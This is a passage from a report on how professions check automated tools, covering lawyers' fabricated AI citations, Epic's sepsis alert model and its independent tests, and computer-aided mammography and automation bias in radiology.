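The duty may still have prevented some errors, but courts already had the power to punish careless lawyers without it. Castel relied on Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has a basis in law. The New York appeals court applied rules against frivolous conduct and false statements. All of these rules would also have covered a citation that a human made up. Comment 8 may matter more in disciplinary cases like Ohio's, where the lawyer was merely inept.

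It is harder to tell whether errors would have been worse without the duty. No one appears to have compared states that require technology training with states that don't, which would be the obvious test. Dividing Charlotin's cases by the number of lawyers in each state would not be enough, because states also differ in how many lawyers use AI, how often judges check citations and how many rulings are easy to find. As DISCO points out, there is no reliable count of all filings from which to calculate an error rate.

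A few compulsory hours of training have not been sufficient in Florida. Ropes & Gray lists cases there, including one in which a lawyer was referred to the state bar for discipline, and the state's highest court evidently thought that certification was needed as well. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 employees, yet he filed quotations that did not exist and then "corrected" them by removing the quotation marks. The court fined him $2,500. Such cases show that trained people still make these errors, but not whether training makes the errors less common.

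People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers, since lawyers' licensing rules do not apply to them. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases involving such people alongside her 114 involving lawyers, so lawyers made up about 42% of the total. In June 2026 the UNC Law Library put lawyers' share at about 40% of 1,058 cases. If the opinions and courses of those months had made lawyers much more careful, their share should have dropped further, unless lawyers were also taking up AI faster than everyone else. This is weak evidence against the training, and it does not show what effect Comment 8 had before 2025.

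Money and time may matter as much as knowledge. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% of the law firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. This figure exaggerates how much riskier small practices are, because they make up most of the profession. But they are also less likely to have a full research subscription or a colleague free to check a brief. Pfefferkorn still favors compulsory training on AI research tools and a signed declaration in every case that the lawyer understands the tools' limits, but expects some lawyers to sign and still file fake citations.

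The fall in cases during 2026 also fits both readings, because penalties were rising, courts were adopting new rules and AI models were changing at the same time. California may provide better evidence from 2027, because its citation rule has a known starting date and applies to lawyers but not to people who represent themselves. If lawyers' share of the state's cases then falls sharply, and neighboring states see no such change, the rule probably caused part of the fall.

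## Medicine: the sepsis warning that hospitals adopted before testing

By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using a program that warned of sepsis, though hardly anyone outside the company that made it had published a test of it. Nurses could check a warning by examining the patient, as a lawyer checks a citation by opening the case, but they learned nothing that way about the patients for whom the program gave no warning.

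Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It kills about 270,000 of the 1.7 million Americans who develop it each year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, fit many other illnesses. Hospitals wanted a warning system for that reason, and also because federal agencies judge them on sepsis.

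### A score inside the medical record

Epic Systems sells the electronic records that more than half of American hospitals use. Its sepsis model runs inside those records:

1. The program collects data that staff have already entered, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders.
2. It gives each item a fixed weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains that the score is supposed to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.
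3. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes.
4. If the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen, an alert appears, and a nurse or doctor decides whether the patient needs tests and antibiotics.

Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. No law required anyone else to confirm this. Pew notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review the model first, and that no formal system tracked its performance across hospitals. Payments from Epic may also have encouraged adoption, in which case the model's popularity was poor evidence that it worked. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency Case Study 1* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case, states that Epic paid various hospitals up to $1 million each to adopt the model.

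### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019. They counted a case as sepsis if it met the federal government's surveillance criteria, or if it had a billing code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

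The AUC was 0.63, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With the alert threshold at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the published figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alerts identified 33% of patients with sepsis (sensitivity), and 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis (positive predictive value). A nurse who examined each flagged patient once, at the first alert, would have examined about eight for each one with sepsis. Patients without an alert were only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall (5.4% compared with 6.6%).

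Eight examinations per case is an optimistic figure, because the score keeps changing and one patient can set off many alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives the study's estimate for staff who re-examined a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours. They would need 109 examinations to find one case, or a chance of about 1% per examination. A score of 6 is supposed to mean a 6% chance of sepsis within six hours, and the shorter window explains only part of the gap.

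MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified only 63% of patients correctly, mistaking its AUC for its accuracy. Based on the table, its accuracy was 80%, lower than the 93% a program would achieve by never raising an alert.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and no change of threshold could have improved the AUC.

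Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Epic said the model might have kept these 183 from being overlooked, while the researchers pointed out that they were only 7% of all the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach one of the 183. That might be worthwhile if each check took a minute, but much less so if each required blood tests.

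The more basic disagreement was over which patients counted as having sepsis, and from when. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. The Michigan team excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. The choice of definition greatly affects how accurate the model appears. In a separate study of 11,512 hospital stays, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, the same model had an AUC of 0.83 and a sensitivity of 86%.

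Later work supported Singh's objection. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist, and her colleagues looked at the scores patients had before treatment. HealthITAnalytics reports that the model, using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, was correct about 53% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. A separate study of 145,885 emergency department visits found a median warning time of zero minutes.

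### Other hospitals and a second version

A follow-up study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients and that the model might be most useful in hospitals with healthier patients. One hospital's result is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will work at another.

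Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's past patients and uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For comparison, the study set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

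| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Epic had evidently fixed much of what its critics had found. The new version beat the old one at every site; the old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also performed fairly well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

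The thresholds still varied widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Michigan's 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

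Those alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 treats as signs of infection, which would make the model look better. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version at Mass General Brigham for almost six months without showing anyone the scores. They then compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition behind Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance, so a vendor could truthfully quote any of the three.

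The mix of patients also matters. About two thirds of the visits in that study were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. Patient mix may also help explain the high figures at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical visit lasted about five hours.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy can also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers judge these models patient by patient. In the four-system test by Wong and colleagues, Emory's AUC was 0.90 when each hospital visit counted once, but 0.76 when each prediction during the visit counted separately. The per-visit figure is useful to a manager who wants a list of patients to watch,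 while the per-prediction figure is closer to a nurse's experience of the alerts.

None of these AUCs measures whether fewer patients die, which Wong and colleagues did not set out to study. Epic told them that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### Who was able to find the fault

Michigan could test the model without Epic's formula because it had the scores and the patients' records, as did every hospital that used the model. Epic says its customers can see how the model works, though Ethics Unwrapped notes that the company treated the model as a trade secret, which kept outside researchers from testing it. Customers were therefore in a much better position to check the model than Loomis's lawyers had been to check COMPAS, the risk score used at his sentencing.

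But most hospitals don't have staff like Michigan's. Singh is a physician who also researches health data, and the 11 co-authors included doctors, engineers, researchers with doctorates and two nurses. Most of the later tests also came from university hospitals.

In April 2020, before the study came out, Michigan switched off the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the complaint against data from four health systems. In the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The nurses were right about the volume, but they could not have seen from the ward that the model was missing two thirds of sepsis cases, because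 a missed case produces no alert.

### How many hospitals test

Most hospitals say they test their predictive models. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, from the federal office that oversees the certification of medical-record software, analyzes a national survey from 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer had checked most or all of their models:

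| Evaluated most or all models for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues got lower figures from the 2023 survey. According to Healthcare Dive, they found that 61% of hospitals using such models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. These figures are close to the 2023 column above, so the two analyses probably differ mainly in whether they count hospitals that tested only a few models.

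Even the lower figures may overstate how much testing hospitals did. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those surveyed in 2024 replied, and a "yes" could mean anything from a study like Michigan's to a look at a few dozen charts. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy.

Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to test, and so were "critical access" hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other. Healthcare Dive also reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models tested more often. Some of the hospitals that lag have less to test, since only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. But a small hospital that buys the software gets the same alerts as Michigan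 and lacks the staff to evaluate them.

The amount of testing needed is also growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and that those hospitals used it for an average of about nine of 16 listed purposes. Even a university hospital would struggle to test nine tools the way Michigan tested one.

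### Specialists in clinical informatics

Medicine had a suitable specialist credential before Epic's model existed. The American Board of Medical Specialties recognized clinical informatics, the study of how information systems affect care, as a subspecialty in 2011, and the first exam was in 2013. Candidates must already be certified in another specialty. The exam covers decision support, data analysis, information systems and managing change, so a physician who passes it should know why a billing code is a poor substitute for a diagnosis.

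However, the exam is multiple-choice, and physicians can pass it without validating a real model. A few thousand physicians hold the certificate in a country with about 6,000 hospitals, and no federal rule requires a hospital to employ one. No one appears to have checked whether hospitals with certified informaticians catch more faulty tools. Still, a certified physician has the standing to ask for a test and the training to understand its results.

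### Disclosure rules and their proposed repeal

The federal government tried to make developers disclose more. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* describes a study of the documents that accompanied widely used prediction models. Most of the documents revealed little about whether anyone had tested the models for fairness, long-term reliability or usefulness. Nigam Shah, a co-author, said it was no wonder that hospitals deployed "useless models, such as the one about sepsis".

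In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule requiring developers of certified medical-record software to describe any predictive tool they supply with it. By the end of that year, they had to provide plain-language information on the tool's purpose, output, unsuitable uses and the data behind it, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). More than 96% of hospitals use certified software (National Law Review), so the rule affects almost all of them. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the information should help users judge whether a tool is valid, fair and safe.

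The rule does not require an independent test, so a developer without an external validation can say that none is available and still comply. A careful reader of such a disclosure might have noticed that Epic had used billing codes, but the AUC in it would still have been Epic's own.

In December 2025 the same office proposed to scrap these descriptions, which it calls AI "model cards". ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one that contains the model cards. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office argues that nobody has shown the cards to be clinically useful. That may well be true, but the requirement had been in force for only about a year. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels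 in a February letter on the proposal. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026.

### FDA policy on decision support

Congress narrowed the FDA's role in December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. An alarm that calls for action within minutes leaves little time for such a review, and the agency's 2022 guidance treated sepsis alarms as devices.

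The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency dropped its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, which widens the range of software that can avoid device rules. But the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the examples of software that remains a device. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington also sees no fundamental deregulatory shift.

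The FDA can review this kind of tool, and in April 2024 it authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, a rival program from Prenosis. But FDA guidance is not binding, and the first version of Epic's sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to set up a body to oversee AI, ask vendors how they tested a tool and on which patients, monitor the tool's performance after installation, and report safety problems confidentially. These steps are much closer to what Michigan did than a model card is. The guidance applies to all specialties, including those without radiology's long-standing quality programs.

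The guidance is voluntary, and the two organizations said a voluntary certification would follow. The Joint Commission could go further and make local testing a condition of accreditation. A 20-bed hospital would then need help, because even with a statistician on staff, it might see too few sepsis cases in a year to measure sensitivity with any precision. Several such hospitals could pool their scores and outcomes and have a university team analyze them, as the nine-hospital study did on a larger scale.

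## Medicine: radiologists and computer-aided mammography

Since the 1990s, some American mammography clinics have pooled their records. Small hospitals would have to do the same to test a sepsis model. Researchers used the mammography records to show that a widely sold program for detecting breast cancer did not measurably help radiologists find more cancers. Their first large study appeared nine years after the program went on sale, and use of such software kept rising after the study was published.

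### Marks on a film

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads it and clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. About five in every thousand women screened have cancer. In the late 1990s, according to the FDA (1998), radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers. Of the 20 they missed, about half looked benign and half had suspicious features that the radiologist overlooked.

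Computer-aided detection was an attempt to catch the overlooked half. The first approved product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, worked like this:

1. A laser scanner converts the film into a digital image, and a program searches it for possible signs of cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium specks.
2. The radiologist reads the film in the ordinary way.
3. The radiologist then switches on the program's marks, which appear over the suspicious places on a monitor.
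4. The radiologist looks at those places again on the original film and decides whether any of them justifies a recall.

The program put two to four marks on a typical woman's mammogram, and nearly all of them were false. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that, by the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, the program would point out one cancer that the radiologist had missed for every 1,000 women screened. Among the same 1,000 women, the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

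The FDA approved ImageChecker in June 1998, after its panel of outside advisers had unanimously endorsed it, as The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported. The agency said the device helped radiologists detect almost 88 cancers in 100, up from about 80. The evidence came from the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms.

Even after the software was approved, radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Congress then required Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare raised the payment. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues put the cost in 2015 at over $400 million a year, with Medicare paying clinics about $7 an exam and many private insurers paying more than $20, whether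 or not the software helped.

### Why the early studies misled

Much of the early evidence came from reader studies, in which radiologists read a selected set of mammograms whose diagnoses were already known. Because cancer is rare, researchers include a much higher proportion of cancers in these sets than a clinic would see, so the studies understate how many false alarms there would be in practice for each cancer found.

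A study from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, shows how much difference this makes. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer had come to light after a negative screening. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%. In the test, that came to about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer. If the same changes occurred in a clinic where five women in a thousand had cancer, there would be about 140. (The test cancers were unusually hard ones, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

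Other researchers worked in real clinics and had each radiologist record a reading, turn on the program's marks, and record a second reading. This design is closer to practice, but it can't show whether radiologists who expect help look less carefully the first time. Some laboratory studies measured only whether the program marked the cancer, but a mark doesn't help the patient if the radiologist dismisses it along with thousands of others.

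### What the registry found

To measure sensitivity, researchers have to find the cancers that radiologists missed. A woman whose mammogram looked normal may be diagnosed months later at a different hospital, and the first radiologist may never hear of it. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, funded by the National Cancer Institute, links clinics' mammogram records to state and regional cancer registries so that researchers can identify the misses, which are cancers that develop within a year of a negative reading.

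Joshua Fenton and his colleagues used this data in 2007 to study 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities had begun using ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare their readings before and after. Lehman and colleagues later studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, comparing 495,818 read with the software and 129,807 read without it. In all, 271 radiologists read the mammograms of 323,973 women.

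*Specificity* in the table is the share of women without cancer whose mammograms the radiologist correctly read as negative.

| | 2007: before software | 2007: after | 2015: without software | 2015: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
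| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |

In Fenton's study, clinics using the software recalled more women and performed about 20% more biopsies, but the number of cancers they found barely changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. Fenton's group estimated that clinics would recall about 157 more women, and perform biopsies on 15 of them, to find one additional cancer. That cancer might well be *ductal carcinoma in situ*, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and often grows slowly. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reports that an accompanying editorial called the results surprising and disappointing.

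Defenders had some reasonable objections. All seven facilities used one company's product, in versions from 2002 or earlier, and only 156 women screened with it had cancer. Fenton's group estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to determine the effect on sensitivity. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected the software to become an increasingly important tool if designers improved it. But hostility to the product probably doesn't explain the result, since one of Fenton's co-authors was a paid adviser to R2 and owned part of the company.

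*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* recounts a 2011 follow-up that again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues then answered most of the remaining objections. They studied only digital images, and their results held when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software. They no longer found extra false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the software's marks, but they still found no benefit.

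Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, Lehman and colleagues found that sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. An earlier reader study had found that radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if the program had not marked it, which would explain the lower sensitivity. Lehman and colleagues urged caution because this was a subgroup and radiologists may have used the software more on difficult cases.

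Radiologists would have found it nearly impossible to notice any of this from inside a clinic. At the seven facilities in Fenton's study, 38 radiologists read the 31,186 mammograms done with the software and missed about 25 cancers, an average of less than one each. They could see the recalls, but had no way of knowing whether the recalls were helping them find more cancer.

The first solid evaluation therefore came nine years after approval, and the second 17 years after. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since researchers had to wait for cancers to appear and for enough clinics to adopt the software. But Fenton's data ended in 2002 and Lehman's in 2009, so analysis and publication took another five or six years each time. Use of the software kept spreading after the 2007 study. By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the consortium were digital images read with it. Lehman and colleagues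 questioned why insurers were still paying extra for the software.

### The second generation goes to trial

Newer programs learn from large collections of past mammograms and give each exam a risk score. Researchers in Sweden tested one of these programs in a randomized trial before most of the country's regions adopted it. Nobody had done this for ImageChecker in the United States.

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard method or to reading with AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how the AI group worked. A program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious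 areas for the radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives later figures of 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives.

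The final results concern *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial was designed to test whether AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure. It met that limit narrowly, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference.

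Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported these results as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93. The count is correct, but a gap of 11 could be chance. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the roughly 75 additional cancers that radiologists with AI found at screening. Every cancer found at screening raises the measured sensitivity, whether or not it would have caused symptoms before the next appointment. Some of the additional cancers would have surfaced years later in a worse state, so finding them early is a real benefit, but others might never have harmed the woman. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show whether the panel is right.

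MASAI is still far better evidence than the FDA had in 1998. It tested radiologists and software working together on women attending routine screening, and checked the results against cancers found later. Its results don't transfer directly to American clinics, where there is usually no second reader for the software to replace.

New versions of the software also come out before trials of older ones finish. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. When researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same past mammograms, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older. Both gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version looks better, but no trial has yet followed women screened with it as MASAI followed its participants.

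Many Swedish regions already use AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said it was fairly easy to start, since a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. England is being more cautious. In November 2026 it launched a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

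### When the suggestion is wrong

A trial like MASAI measures the average effect of a good program. To see what happens when a program is wrong, researchers have to plant errors or collect real ones. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues planted errors among the suggestions in the mammogram experiment described earlier, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The suggestions were ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale that runs from a normal result to a strong suspicion of cancer.

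The suggested rating was right for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it before the 12 wrong ratings appeared. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
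| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the software's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked its staff only in those cases would not learn who could catch the software's errors. Experience helped, but even the best group rated only 45.5% of the misleading cases correctly, and that figure is rough because the group had only five people. The experiment also used different images for correct and wrong suggestions, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate.

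A smaller study from July 2026 avoids that last problem because the same people read the same cases twice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked at the images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

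The tool's false alarms did no such harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with AI and 21% without, so they were evidently able to dismiss a bad mark. This fits the drop in sensitivity among Lehman's 107 radiologists and suggests that the dangerous error is a missing mark. Dratsch's readers, by contrast, did follow suggestions that were too high, especially if they were inexperienced. This may be because they were shown a suggested conclusion about the whole case rather than marks showing where to look.

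Deep experience may protect people better in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but 7 of 30 when shown false AI findings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with and without the false findings. But the study had only nine readers, and it tested false alarms, not misses.

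All of this is consistent with MASAI, whose results already include any harm from automation bias. The program was right often enough for the gains to outweigh that harm. With a worse program, or a good one that deteriorates after a change of scanner, the harm could outweigh the gains.

Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the system's confidence levels, teaching them how it produces its results, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The experiment did not test any of these.

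### Physicists, inspectors and the College's schemes

Radiology had unusually strong systems for checking equipment before any of this software existed. Hospitals employ medical physicists, who specialize in measuring radiation and image quality. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, every American mammography facility needs accreditation and a federal certificate, and a physicist must survey its equipment every year. Staff regularly X-ray a *phantom*, a block containing artificial specks and lumps, and check that enough of them are visible. Facilities must also follow up positive mammograms and compare them with biopsy results.

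The phantom tests image quality against known answers, so it can reveal a blurred image but can't measure how many cancers a detection program finds. The follow-up rule comes closer to measuring that, but a clinic has to review a missed cancer only if it hears about it. It took the consortium's researchers to discover that computer-aided detection wasn't working.

The American College of Radiology, the profession's main American body, has since built three schemes for AI:

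- ARCH-AI, launched in mid-2024, recognizes facilities that have a committee to govern AI, an inventory of their tools, and procedures for testing and monitoring them.
- Assess-AI, introduced late that year, is a national registry that tracks how tools perform after installation.
- A practice standard, which the American College of Radiology (2026) approved jointly with a society for imaging informatics, advises facilities to test each tool locally before using it, watch for declining performance, and decide in advance when to stop.

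Formal AI accreditation does not exist yet. The American College of Radiology expects its council to approve a program in spring 2027, according to *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Local testing is the most valuable part of the American College of Radiology's quality assurance program. Christoph Wald, who chaired the college's informatics commission, told Healthcare Innovation that facilities must test even an FDA-cleared product themselves (*American College of Radiology Develops AI Quality Assurance Program*). That advice would have helped radiologists in 1998, though a clinic that sees a few dozen cancers a year could not have tested ImageChecker's sensitivity on its own.

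Uptake has been modest. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, written after the registry opened, reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities were in ARCH-AI and more than 50 other systems were preparing to join. Only four systems were fully supplying data to Assess-AI, with dozens more at earlier stages. The college's 2026 announcement gives no newer totals.

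### Have the schemes caught a bad tool?

The announcement explains how Assess-AI could reveal a failing product but gives no example of one it has found. The registry is young and may not have had time to find one, and a hospital that finds a fault may cancel the contract without telling anyone. So the lack of a public example is weak evidence against the schemes, but there is no good evidence for them either.

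A sceptic would first question how facilities earn ARCH-AI recognition. AHRA, an association of radiology managers, says the programme recognizes organizations that "attest" to having the right procedures. A hospital can truthfully attest that it has a testing procedure without having run a test that a bad tool would fail. The American College of Radiology's *ARCH AI* page also lists participation in the Assess-AI registry among the criteria, which is more demanding. But when 22 systems held recognition, at most four could have been fully live in the registry.

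A more serious limitation is that the registry cannot detect errors the tool and the radiologist share. It compares each AI result with the radiologist's report, from which a language model extracts the finding. If both miss something, the registry records a success. Automation bias produces such shared misses, so the registry is least reliable in the most dangerous cases. It is better at detecting a sudden rise in disagreement between a tool and radiologists, for instance after a hospital changes scanners, and facilities can then examine the disputed cases.

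For breast cancer, the college may not have even that much. The uses it listed for Assess-AI in 2026 include measuring breast density and detecting bleeding in the brain and several other conditions, but not finding cancer on a mammogram. The consortium's existing method of linking readings to later diagnoses is a better check. If clinics also recorded which product and version they used for each mammogram, researchers could compare missed cancers by product, though they would have to wait at least a year for the cancers to appear.

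## Auditing: from the Equity Funding fraud to artificial intelligence in the audit

Unlike radiologists, who can leave the testing of equipment to physicists, financial auditors have to check software as part of their main job, because the companies they examine keep their accounts on computers. Auditors have built a large specialty for testing clients' systems, but they have been much slower to find out whether their own automated tools improve their audits.

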